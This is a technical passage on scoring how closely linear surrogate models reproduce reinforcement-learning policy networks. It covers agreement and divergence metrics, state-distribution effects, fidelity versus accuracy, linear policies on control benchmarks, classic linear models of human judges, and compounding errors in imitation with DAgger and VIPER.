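Verbal scales for kappa are not much help. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) calls the usual one somewhat arbitrary. That scale rates 0.49 as "moderate" agreement, while another interpretation cited in the same overview treats anything below 0.60 as a significant level of disagreement. Kappa is more useful for comparing tasks with different numbers of actions. Guessing uniformly at random gives 50 per cent agreement on the cart task, which has two actions, and under 6 per cent on Seaquest, which has 18, but a κ of about 0 on both.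 *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) uses kappa for this reason on language-model benchmarks with different numbers of possible answers.

Kappa also has limitations. It counts every disagreement equally, so when the policy pushes right, a surrogate that coasts is penalised as much as one that pushes left. It also doesn't show which actions the surrogate gets wrong. If the policy and surrogate both take the same single action throughout, Pₑ is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. In the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, the network that Qian and colleagues trained with A2C took a single action throughout its rollout. They point out that every surrogate matches such a policy trivially, so the match is uninformative.

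### Divergence between action probabilities

Comparing only top choices ignores the policy's confidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two pairs of predictions. In the first pair, one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and the other gives 0.51 and 0.49. The predictions are almost identical, but their top choices differ. In the second pair, one model gives 0.99 and 0.01, and the other gives 0.51 and 0.49. Their top choices match, although the first model is nearly certain and the second has almost no preference.

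The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between the full sets of probabilities. In one state it is

KL(π ‖ p) = Σₖ π(k | s) log [π(k | s) / pₖ(s)],

where π(k | s) is the policy's probability for action k, pₖ(s) is the surrogate's, and the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when the two agree exactly and has no upper limit. For Goel and colleagues' near-identical pair it is 0.0008. For the other pair it is 0.62 if the confident model is the policy and 1.57 if the confident model is the surrogate. The order therefore matters, and a report has to state it. With the policy first, the penalty is heaviest where the surrogate gives a very low probability to something the policy often does. If the surrogate gives it zero probability, as a decision tree may, the divergence is infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by averaging each side's divergence from the midpoint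 between them. It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

Softmax regression already minimises the average KL divergence, because the loss in the previous section equals that divergence plus the policy's entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are and doesn't depend on the surrogate. If a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, a perfect surrogate still has a loss of 0.69 but a divergence of 0, so the divergence is the better number to publish. Neither can be calculated for a DQN policy unless researchers turn its Q-values into probabilities, and the result depends on how they do it.

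Averaging the divergence over states also hides errors on rare actions. Suppose the driving policy is certain in every state and brakes in 2 per cent of them, while the surrogate gives braking a probability of 2 per cent everywhere. The divergence is 0.02 in the ordinary states and 3.9 in the braking states, but the average is only 0.098.

*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) analyses how such averaging affects the fit itself when robots learn by imitating people. If a person uses different sub-policies in different regions, the standard loss weights the robot's divergence from each sub-policy by how often that sub-policy occurs in the data. Under simplifying assumptions, the robot's learned parameters are a sum of the sub-policies' parameters, with weights that also depend on frequency. A surrogate with one set of coefficients is affected in much the same way.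 Braking is rare, so it has little influence on the coefficients, and the resulting poor fit on braking barely lowers the average score.

Goel and colleagues propose a score that uses probabilities and corrects for chance. They start from the probability that two models agree if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities, which is the sum of p₁(k)p₂(k) over all answers k. Their correction depends on how often each model is right, so it can't be computed from a log of a policy's actions, which contains no right answers. The uncorrected sum is also an odd measure of fidelity, because two identical policies that choose between two actions with equal probability score only 0.5.

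### A policy, a family and a set of states

Each of these scores depends on the family of surrogates and the set of states as well as the policy, and changing any of the three can change the score greatly.

How well a surrogate matches a policy depends heavily on the states used to measure it. Suppose the state is one number s and the policy applies a force equal to s². If s is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight line through the forces has an R² of 0.94. If s is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best line is flat and R² is 0. An engineer whose rollouts contain only positive values of s would therefore call this policy nearly linear. The match depends just as much on the surrogate family, because a weighted sum that includes s² as a feature is exact on both ranges.

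Researchers choose states in very different ways. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use clustered, slightly noisy states, so a score on them describes the policy's usual region and its surroundings, with less weight on what happens most often. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended the border-point method of Li and colleagues to Ms. Pac-Man. The game has nine actions, and they fitted their surrogates to one border point for each of the 36 pairs of actions. A softmax rule with 16 features and nine actions has 153 weights and constants, so a good fit to 36 points would be almost no evidence that it matches the policy. Even a good score on many fresh border points would only show that the surrogate matches the policy where two actions are nearly tied. In *ReShap*, the same two researchers and a third fit to every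 state that the policy visits.

The surrogate that researchers obtain may also not be the best one in its family. Fitting action numbers by least squares can give a poor score for a policy that a linear softmax rule would match well. A low score from one fit is therefore weak evidence that no linear rule would match the policy well.

### Fidelity without accuracy

A surrogate can match its network closely and still be less accurate than the network about the world. *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (Eshbaugh, 2025), also titled *Faithful to What?*, measures this gap. Its networks predict numbers rather than control anything, so the comparison is easy because the true answers are known.

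Eshbaugh defines the *linearity score* of a network f as

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

where g is the best linear surrogate and x is drawn from the chosen domain. This is R² with the network's output as the target. For each of four datasets, Eshbaugh trained a small ReLU network on the data, a linear model on the same data, and a linear surrogate on the network's outputs. One dataset is artificial and follows y = x·sin(x) plus noise. The others are medical insurance costs (predicted from features such as age, body mass index and smoking), the strength of concrete, and house values in Californian districts from the 1990 census. The last three columns give R² against the true values.

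| Dataset | Linearity score | Network | Linear model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x·sin(x) | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Concrete strength | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| California housing | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The text of the study gives a score of 0.6659 for the insurance surrogate and concludes that it does clearly worse than the linear model. Both results tables give 0.78, the second as an average over five runs that hardly varied. The lower figure is probably a mistake, since 0.6659 also appears in the table as the linearity score for concrete.

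With the corrected figure, the gap is smaller but still there. The surrogate has a linearity score of 0.92, but it keeps none of the network's advantage over an ordinary linear model, which is about 0.08 in R². A reader could wrongly take the score to mean that the surrogate keeps most of what the network has learned.

In all four datasets, the surrogate and the linear model fitted directly to the data score within 0.013 of each other. Least squares makes this almost unavoidable. On the data used for fitting, the linear model has the smallest squared error of any linear rule, so the surrogate can at best equal it. The two differ only by the linear trend in the network's errors. This trend is small in a well-trained network, because removing it is an easy way to reduce error, so the surrogate is close to the linear model that researchers could have fitted without a network.

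The linearity score times the network's R² also approximates the surrogate's R² against the truth, and equals it if the network's errors are uncorrelated with its outputs and with the features. For insurance, this gives 0.92 × 0.87 = 0.80, close to the 0.78 in the tables and far from 0.67. For concrete and California, it gives 0.57 and 0.55, compared with reported values of 0.58 and 0.57.

Eshbaugh concludes that the part of the network's function that the linear fit misses often carries the critical predictive signal. This has to be true of the network's advantage over a linear model, since whatever a network adds to the best linear model must be nonlinear. But the linear part can still be important. In the insurance data, the network predicts 87 per cent of the variance, and the linear part alone accounts for 78 per cent.

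The artificial dataset is the extreme case. The curve x·sin(x) is symmetric about zero, so the best line over the range from −4 to 4 is flat. The network learned the curve almost as well as the noise allows, but its linearity score is about zero. A surrogate with x·sin(x) as a feature would score nearly 1.

Eshbaugh's April 2026 workshop poster adds a test under distribution shift, where the states or cases encountered later differ from those used for fitting. For California, Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80 per cent of districts by income, then scored the network and the surrogate on those districts and on the two tails. Errors are root mean squared errors against the true house values, in units of $100,000.

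| Districts by income | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Bottom 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Top 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error is about $20,000 larger than the network's. In the top tenth it is about $9,000 smaller than the network's, but the linearity score is almost unchanged, so the score does not reflect this reversal. In the bottom tenth the score falls by more than half, yet the surrogate's error against the true values is slightly lower than in the middle. Part of this fall may come from the denominator of R², which is the variance of the network's estimates. If the estimates for poor districts lie close together, even a modest mismatch between the surrogate and the network lowers the score considerably.

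These figures come from one dataset, and the poster gives no intervals for them. A score of 0.65 also leaves about a third of the network's variance unexplained, so the surrogate only partly matches the network. A near-perfect copy could not show as large a reversal, because two rules with nearly equal outputs have nearly equal errors.

Whether any of this is a defect depends on how the surrogate is used. The last two columns matter for estimating house values. But a surrogate meant to describe the network should repeat the network's mistakes, so its better estimates for rich districts, where it fails to copy those mistakes, count against it. An auditor who judged the network by its surrogate would overestimate the network's accuracy in rich districts and underestimate it in the middle range. Policies rarely come with a list of correct actions, so the nearest equivalent of accuracy is return,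 which can also vary independently of fidelity.

### Reporting a score

A fidelity score needs a baseline for comparison. The simplest baseline always chooses the policy's most common action, which already scores 98 per cent in the braking example. Many policies also hold an action for several steps. If a policy changes its action every tenth step on average, a rule that repeats the policy's previous action agrees with it 90 per cent of the time without using the state. A surrogate with 91 per cent agreement would be little better than this rule, even though its kappa might be high. For divergence, the natural baseline assigns each action a probability equal to its overall frequency, whatever the state. The 0.098 above was the score of such a rule.

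An existing simple tool makes a more demanding baseline. *Petal-X* (2024) fits linear surrogates to SCORE2, a medical model of cardiovascular risk, and separates the choice of a metric from the level of fidelity to require. It sets that level by comparing the surrogates with the graphical score charts for the same model. The surrogates matched SCORE2's ranking of patients slightly more closely than the charts did, so the study judged them adequate. A threshold based on an existing tool is easier to defend than a round number such as 90 per cent.

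Confidence intervals, like test data, should be based on whole rollouts rather than individual steps. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the policy on 95 per cent of steps across 20 rollouts of 500 steps each. Treating all 10,000 steps as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.4 points. But if agreement varies between rollouts with a standard deviation of 6 points, the interval based on the 20 rollouts is about ±2.8 points.

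The bootstrap can also give an interval for scores that are not simple averages, such as kappa. *Whose Safety?* uses it for agreement between its two raters, with 2,000 resamples and the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. For a policy, each resample should draw whole rollouts with replacement and recompute the score from all their steps. This interval applies to only one network, so a claim about all networks that a training algorithm produces requires testing several that were trained separately.

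Scoring a surrogate separately in each region can reveal failures that a good average hides. *SLIM* (2026) provides an example from outside reinforcement learning. It merges eight specialised versions of a language model in varying proportions and uses a quadratic surrogate to predict each mixture's benchmark scores. Over 150 test mixtures of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.936 for the average but −0.24 for mathematics, where the surrogate tended to rank the mixtures in the wrong order. For a policy, the regions might be the cart near the edge of the track, the pole past five degrees, or the first second of a rollout. Researchers should choose the regions before they see the errors, and report the policy's variance in each one alongside R².

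Each rare action needs two figures. For braking, these are the share of the policy's braking states in which the surrogate also brakes, and the share of the surrogate's braking states in which the policy also brakes. The surrogate that brakes in 40 states has 100 per cent on the first and 50 per cent on the second. Both figures should be reported with the number of separate occasions they are based on, because 200 braking states may come from only 15 occasions on which the car slowed down. Even if the surrogate brakes on all 15, and the occasions are independent, the data are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 18 per cent at the 95 per cent level.

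## Why a linear rule can match a complex policy

A weighted sum of four features may reproduce nearly all of the output of a policy network with thousands of weights. The task may have a simple solution that the network has learned. The network may also look linear because the recorded states cover a small range, because the features are correlated, or because the score only measures whether the highest-ranked action matches. These explanations justify very different conclusions about the network, and a fidelity score doesn't distinguish between them.

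### A task whose best policy is linear

In the linear-quadratic regulator, a classical problem in control theory, the best policy is exactly linear. The state x and the action u are lists of numbers, and the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

where A and B are fixed matrices and w is random noise. Each step costs xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ, so distance from zero and forceful actions are both expensive. Mania and colleagues, who propose the problem as a benchmark for reinforcement learning, also state its solution. Under mild conditions, the lowest average cost comes from u = Kx, where K is one fixed matrix that depends only on A, B, Q and R.

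The one-dimensional case shows why. Let the next state be x + u + w and the cost of a step be x² + u². Suppose the expected future cost from state x is px² plus a constant. The best action then minimises u² + p(x + u)², and setting the derivative to zero gives u = −px/(1 + p). This action is linear in x because the derivative of a quadratic cost is linear. Substituting it back into the cost gives p² = p + 1, so p is about 1.618 and the best action is about −0.618x.

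On this task a good network has to be nearly linear. The optimal action in state x is −0.618x, and any other action u raises the expected cost by 2.618(u + 0.618x)². The network's average cost per step therefore exceeds the optimum by 2.618 times its mean squared departure from this linear rule over the states it visits. If the noise has a variance of 1, the optimum is 1.618 per step. A network within 1 per cent of that has a mean squared departure of at most 0.0062, which puts its linearity score at about 0.98 or higher.

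This argument works because every state has a single best action and departures from it reduce the reward. It applies only partly to the cart and pole. The sine of the pole's angle governs how fast the pole falls, and up to the 12-degree lean that ends a run, it differs from the angle itself by less than 1 per cent. The physics is therefore close to linear, which helps to explain why linear rules can balance the pole. But the reward doesn't depend on the push, so many different policies earn the maximum reward, and some of them may be far from linear.

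### Linear policies that walk and run

Simulated robots are much less like the regulator, because the forces on them change abruptly when their feet strike the ground. Even so, Rajeswaran et al. and Mania et al. trained linear policies directly on reward and obtained high scores on robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

| Task | Linear, Rajeswaran and colleagues | Neural network | Best linear, Mania and colleagues |
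|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 131 | 365 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,149 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

The network scores are earlier published results for TRPO, a standard training algorithm. The last column gives the best result over every setting and three random seeds, so it overstates typical performance. When Mania and colleagues repeated the search with 100 seeds, it succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on most tasks but only 20 per cent on the walker.

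The humanoid simulator awards 5 points for every step without a fall, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. More of a score of 6,440 may therefore come from staying upright than from running. Mania and colleagues removed this bonus during training because with it their search produced policies that stood still.

Networks were already ahead on some tasks in 2018. On the half-cheetah, a network trained with the SAC algorithm scored about 11,500 after ten million steps, compared with 5,024 for the linear policy. Recht, who had helped produce the linear results, concluded in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the benchmarks seem to reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) trained linear policies by imitation, which is closer to fitting a surrogate. They did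 well on several tasks, but not on the ant or the humanoid within a reasonable training time. Good linear policies for both bodies already existed, so the search may have been the problem rather than the linear form.

Some of the linear humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and some moved in a swirl. A network trained on the same task might have learned any of these gaits, or one that no linear policy can produce.

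### A narrow range of states

The linear policies may have succeeded partly because of how the benchmarks are designed. Rollouts start upright and close to the normal gait, and most of them end when the robot falls. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that policies trained this way, whatever their form, worked only in the very narrow range of states they had visited in training. When the researchers started some of the walker's rollouts flat on the ground, a linear policy could still learn to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than the network's.

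Over a small enough range, a smooth function is close to a straight line. Suppose a policy observes one number x and applies the force tanh(x), which is almost equal to x near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. If x in the recorded states is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, the best linear fit is about 0.92x, with an R² above 0.99. At x = 0.6, two standard deviations from the mean, the line gives 0.55 and the policy 0.54. At x = 3, the line gives about 2.8 and the policy 0.995. That state is ten standard deviations from the mean, so a test set drawn from the same rollouts would almost never include one like it.

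The slope of 0.92 has an exact meaning. A least-squares slope is the covariance of x and the policy's output, divided by the variance of x. For a normal variable X with variance σ² and a smooth function f, Stein's lemma gives

Cov(X, f(X)) = σ² · E[f′(X)].

For normally distributed states, the fitted slope equals the policy's average gradient, E[f′(X)]. The normal density φ with mean μ satisfies (x − μ)φ(x) = −σ²φ′(x), so integration by parts gives Cov(X, f(X)) = σ²E[f′(X)], and dividing by the variance σ² gives the slope. The gradient of tanh is 1 at zero and falls towards 0 on either side, and it averages 0.92 over these states. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.3, the same policy would have an average gradient of 0.61, so the surrogate's weight would be about a third lower, although R² would still be 0.93.

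The lemma also holds for several features if they are jointly normal and include everything the policy uses. Each weight is then the average effect on the output of a small rise in one feature while the others stay fixed, even if the features are correlated. However, recorded states are rarely normally distributed. With one feature, the slope is still a weighted average of the policy's gradients, but with several correlated features, the weights may not be such averages.

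Averaging a policy's gradients can also hide large differences between them. The line fitted to the policy s² in the previous section was flat between −1 and 1 because the negative gradients on one side cancelled the positive gradients on the other. Wabartha and Pineau's small network used a different linear function at almost every step, but a single line could still match such a network closely if the functions differed only slightly.

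Narrowing the range of inputs around a jump in the policy does not improve the linear fit. Suppose the policy pushes with force 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. If x is normally distributed with mean zero, the best line has an R² of 2/π, or about 0.64, however small the standard deviation is.

### Correlated features and interchangeable weights

Two surrogates with different weights can give nearly the same outputs. For example, two features, x₁ and x₂, might each be scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.5. One rule is 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ and the other is x₁ + x₂. The first has a variance of 0.64 + 0.16 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.12, the second has a variance of 3, and their covariance is 1.8. The correlation between the rules is therefore 1.8/√(1.12 × 3), or about 0.98, although the first gives x₁ twice the weight of x₂ and the second weights them equally.

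With uncorrelated features the figure would be 0.95, and with a correlation of 0.95 between the features it would be above 0.998. Shifting weight from one feature to the other changes the output by a multiple of x₁ − x₂, which is small when the features move together. If the policy were exactly linear and the surrogate had all the right features, least squares would still recover 0.8 and 0.4. But when this shift barely changes the loss, a little curvature in the policy or one missing feature can change the weights substantially. Only states where the features don't move together can show reliably which feature the policy responds to.

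The interchange works badly when features with weights of the same sign are negatively correlated. At a correlation of −0.5, the two rules correlate at only 0.87. The cart's velocity and the pole's velocity are probably such a pair, because a push to the right moves the cart right and swings the pole left. This helps explain why the DQN and PPO rules disagreed in the state worked through at the start, even though all their weights had the same signs. In that state, the cart and the pole were moving in opposite directions, so the two velocity terms largely cancelled.

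### Linear models of human judges

Psychologists fitted linear surrogates to people long before anyone fitted them to policy networks. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted one weighted sum of the 11 scores to each clinician's ratings. For the typical clinician, this sum correlated at 0.77 with the ratings, accounting for about 59 per cent of their variance, even though many clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores.

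Goldberg then compared the clinicians' ratings and the models' ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical clinician's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28 and the typical model's at 0.31, and 25 of the 29 models did better than the clinician they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the clinicians in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

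His explanation was that people are inconsistent: a tired or distracted clinician may rate the same profile differently on another day, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. A linear model loses whatever is valid in the clinician's nonlinear reasoning, but here it gained more by removing random error. Averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings had already cancelled out much of that error, and the average correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, slightly better than the 0.33 for the linear model of that average. A network that always gives the same output for the same state has no such error to remove, so a linear surrogate that gets more reward than its network needs a different explanation.

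Dawes had thought that these models also distilled the judge's expertise. He admitted that he had been wrong in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). He had asked an assistant to replace the judges' weights with random ones but keep the signs, so that each feature still moved the prediction in the sensible direction. In each of several studies, they scaled the features to a common variance and tried 10,000 sets of weights. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, and Dawes reprinted it in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The figures are average correlations with the true outcome.

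| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by 80 students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by 41 students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later staff ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
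| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

In three of the five studies, random weights did better than weights fitted to the judges, so the fitted weights can't have contained much special expertise. Dawes concluded that linear rules are very useful for making decisions but are "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit the data too easily.

The table compares the rules with outcomes, but a surrogate has to match the judge, and random weights are less impressive for that purpose. In the ellipse study, people saw every combination of size, eccentricity and greyness, so the features were uncorrelated. With three such features, scores from random positive weights have an average correlation of 0.87 with scores from equal weights, and 0.87 × 0.97 gives the 0.84 in the table. A correlation of 0.87 corresponds to an R² of 0.75, which would be mediocre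 for a surrogate.

The ellipses illustrate another reason why linear rules fit. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its three dimensions. Although every term is a product, an equally weighted sum of the dimensions correlated with the value at 0.97. Dawes attributes such results to *conditional monotonicity*: raising one feature raises the output whatever the values of the others. If the three dimensions had run symmetrically from negative to positive, the products would have had no correlation with the sum.

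Noise in the features can also make the best rule closer to linear. Dawes and Mark Gold started with a rule that outputs yes only when two variables both exceed a threshold, so its boundary is a right angle. As they added measurement error, the best boundary approached a straight line. A policy trained on noisy sensors may likewise be closer to linear than one trained on exact readings.

A linear rule can fit well and still miss a systematic pattern. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* later reanalysed the data Goldberg used and found a better fit with models that also account for how widely the scores are scattered within a patient's profile.

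### Taking the largest score

When a policy chooses from a set of actions, the surrogate only has to rank the policy's choice first. If each of the surrogate's scores is within ε of the policy's score for the same action, both choose the same action whenever the policy's best score exceeds its second best by more than 2ε.

The tanh policy shows how much error this can remove. If it pushes right when tanh(x) is positive and left when it is negative, the line 0.92x makes the same choice in every state. At x = 3 the line is still wrong by about 1.8, but this doesn't change the action. Any line through zero with a positive slope also matches every action of the policy with the jump, even though no linear fit to that policy could have an R² above 0.64.

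Errors that vary from state to state do cause some disagreements. Suppose the difference between two actions' scores is normally distributed with mean zero for both the policy and the surrogate, and the two differences have correlation r. The policy and surrogate then agree on the action in a fraction 1 − arccos(r)/π of states. For the pair of rules above, r = 0.98, so they choose the same action in 94 per cent of states, even though their scores differ in practically every state. Most disagreements occur where the two actions score almost equally. Where the first rule's score difference is at least half a standard deviation from zero, the two rules disagree in fewer than 1 in 200 states.

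How much this helps depends on how often the policy is near a tie between actions, as a DQN is when the pole is steady. If the DQN's Q-values are accurate, a single wrong action in such a state reduces the return only slightly, provided the original policy chooses the actions after that.

Dawes makes a similar argument about human decisions. Universities choose the best applicants from a pool, so only the order of the scores matters. He also describes how researchers helped the Denver police choose a new bullet by giving equal weight to stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. All but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet in both stopping power and probability of harm. Dawes notes that any weighting would have selected one of those eight. Similarly, if one action is better than the rest on every feature, any weights with the right signs will select it.

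### Policy or data

The regulator best supports a conclusion about the policy itself. If a task's only optimal policy is linear and departures from it greatly reduce performance, a network that performs nearly perfectly must be close to linear in the states it visits. Few tasks are known to meet these conditions, and a high score for a linear policy trained on reward doesn't show that a task does.

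When the data cover only a narrow range of states, how well a linear rule fits depends on that range as well as on the policy. The fitted slope describes how the network behaves in those states, but the fit may be good because the range is narrow. Near zero, for example, the same line fits tanh(x), x and countless other functions that differ only further out.

Correlation between features is a property of the data alone. The 0.98 above depends only on that correlation and on two sets of weights, not on any network. Taking the largest score involves only the last step of the policy.

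Researchers could use random weights, as Dawes did, to check whether the sizes of any surrogate's weights matter. They would keep the signs of the fitted weights, draw thousands of sets of random sizes, rescale each resulting rule to best fit the policy, and score it on the same test states as the surrogate. Suppose the fitted surrogate has an R² of 0.97. If the random rules average 0.75, the sizes of the weights matter on those states. If they average 0.96, the data support few conclusions about the weights beyond their signs.

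## What happens when the surrogate takes the actions itself

When a surrogate takes the actions itself, its mistakes can lead to states it was never fitted on. Suppose a surrogate balancing a pole on a cart makes one wrong push when the pole leans two degrees. The network would have brought the pole back, but now the pole leans three degrees and is falling faster. If the network never let this happen in its rollouts, the surrogate's training data contain no such state. The surrogate then has to extrapolate from states where the pole was near vertical, so it is more likely to make another wrong push and move even further from the data.

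Errors can accumulate even when every action has the right sign. Suppose each step turns a state x into 1.6x + u, and the policy's action is u = −1.1x. This leaves 0.5x, so the deviation halves at each step. The earlier surrogate, which always applies half the policy's force and still has an R² of 0.75, leaves 1.05x. The deviation then grows by 5 per cent a step and is more than eleven times as large after 50 steps.

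### The quadratic bound

In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on how much return an imitator can lose this way. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate it in a form that is easy to derive. Suppose a run has T steps, each worth between 0 and 1 points, and the surrogate disagrees with the policy in a fraction e of the states that the policy visits. Start both from the same state, with the same random events. Their runs are identical until the first disagreement. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is at most eT, and the surrogate can then lose at most T points, so its expected loss is at most

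eT × T = eT².

With e = 0.01 and T = 200, the bound eT² is 400 points. The run is worth only 200, so the bound guarantees nothing despite 99 per cent agreement. A bound of eT, which grows linearly with run length, would be 2 points. The bound eT² is below T only when the error rate is below 1/T, which is 0.5 per cent for this run and 0.2 per cent for the 500-step cart.

The bound is pessimistic, but some tasks come close to it. Foster and colleagues note that Ross and Bagnell found a task with only three states in which the loss grows this way. Consider a surrogate that errs with probability 0.01 at each step, in a task where the first error forfeits that step's point and all later ones. Its expected loss over T steps is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ for t from 1 to T. The loss is 2.0 points for 20 steps and 7.2 for 40, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. For 200 steps, it is 114 points.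 If each error instead cost one point and the surrogate recovered by the next step, the expected loss over 200 steps would be only 2 points.

Which of these cases applies depends partly on the task. Foster and colleagues define a task's *recoverability*, μ, as the most return that a single wrong action can lose if the original policy takes every action after it. This loss is close to zero when the pole is near vertical, but when the cart is at the edge of the track it may be all the return from the rest of the run.

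Recoverability alone doesn't protect a surrogate, because the policy doesn't take over after an error. An exact identity shows what else matters. Let V(s) be the policy's expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) its expected return if it first takes action a. Then

policy's return − surrogate's return = expected sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the surrogate's run,

where the states and actions are the surrogate's own. For a deterministic policy, a term is zero wherever the two agree and at most μ where they disagree. The loss is therefore at most μeT, provided that researchers measure e on the states the surrogate reaches. With μ = 1 and e = 0.01, this gives the 2 points of the linear bound.

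The identity also suggests a test between logged and live replay. Researchers can let the surrogate act, query the network at every state the surrogate reaches, and count the disagreements. If agreement is 99 per cent in the network's rollouts but 80 per cent in the surrogate's, the surrogate is drifting into states where it matches the network less often.

### DAgger and VIPER

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, adds such states to the training data. For a surrogate, it works as follows:

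1. Record rollouts of the policy and fit a surrogate to them.
2. Run the surrogate, and query the policy for its action in every state the surrogate reaches.
3. Add these states to the earlier data, labelled with the policy's actions, and fit the surrogate again to everything.
4. Repeat, and keep the version that performs best in fresh runs.

After one round, the data include a state where the pole leans three degrees and the push the network would make there. When an imitator learns from a human driver, someone has to label thousands of states the driver never reached. Labelling states with a network takes very little compute, so this drawback hardly applies to surrogates unless researchers have only a log of the network's behaviour or can't safely run the surrogate.

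DAgger can't make a linear rule fit a policy that isn't linear. It can also worsen the fit in ordinary states, because a single set of weights has to cover a wider range of states. If the states the surrogate visits widened the data as much as in the tanh(x) example of the previous section, the refitted rule would respond about a third more weakly near zero, where the original fit was nearly perfect.

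Bastani and colleagues' algorithm for extracting trees, VIPER, adds weights to DAgger so that the surrogate fits best where mistakes are expensive. It draws each training state with a probability proportional to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the return at stake between following the policy and taking the worst available action. Suppose that with the pole steady, the Q-values for the two pushes are 90.2 and 90.0, while near the edge of the track they are 60 and 3. The weights are 0.2 and 57, so the state near the edge counts 285 times as much. In a linear fit, the same weights could multiply each state's term in the loss. With many actions they are cruder, because one disastrous option gives a state a large weight even if the surrogate would never choose it.

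### Log loss and its assumption

Foster and colleagues show that an imitator can sometimes avoid the quadratic penalty without querying the policy at all. They fit it with log loss, the loss that softmax regression minimises when the record contains only chosen actions. Suppose the policy is deterministic and belongs to a set of |Π| candidates, and researchers have n rollouts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator loses at most

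8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible return. The length of the run matters only through R. With a point for every step, R equals T and the bound is linear. For example, with 1,000 candidates, runs of 200 steps, 10,000 rollouts and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 1.7 points.

Minimising log loss over all steps is the same as maximum-likelihood estimation for whole rollouts. It therefore controls the chance that the policy and the surrogate differ anywhere in a rollout, rather than their average error per step. That chance is the same whichever of them is in control, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. This result concerns how fast errors vanish as data accumulate, so it doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. A surrogate that still disagrees with the policy in 1 per cent of logged states after fitting may lose as much as their analysis allows.

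The guarantee assumes that the candidates include the policy itself. Linear rules can satisfy this assumption. For softmax rules with d weights, Foster and colleagues derive a loss of order Rd/n, up to logarithmic factors, provided the policy being imitated is also such a rule. A neural policy generally isn't one. The main exception is a deterministic policy whose choices all match those of a linear rule, because a softmax rule with large enough weights comes arbitrarily close to it. If agreement levels off below 100 per cent however many rollouts researchers add, the assumption fails.

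The experiments in the same paper don't test this case either. In a walking task and the Atari game Beam Rider, the imitators' losses didn't grow noticeably with the length of the run when total reward was held to a fixed scale. But Foster and colleagues gave each imitator the same architecture as its expert so that the assumption would hold. The loss did rise with length in another task, which involved closing brackets in the right order, and they attribute this to the more complex policy that longer sequences require.

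The result is weaker for imitators that can't represent the policy. The length of the run doesn't appear explicitly in the bound, but the bound depends on the χ² divergence over whole rollouts, which can grow with the length. If the best surrogate gives the policy's action a probability of 0.99 at every step, the divergence over 200 steps is 0.99⁻²⁰⁰ − 1, or about 6.5. The bound on the loss is then of the order of 6.5R, well above the entire return.

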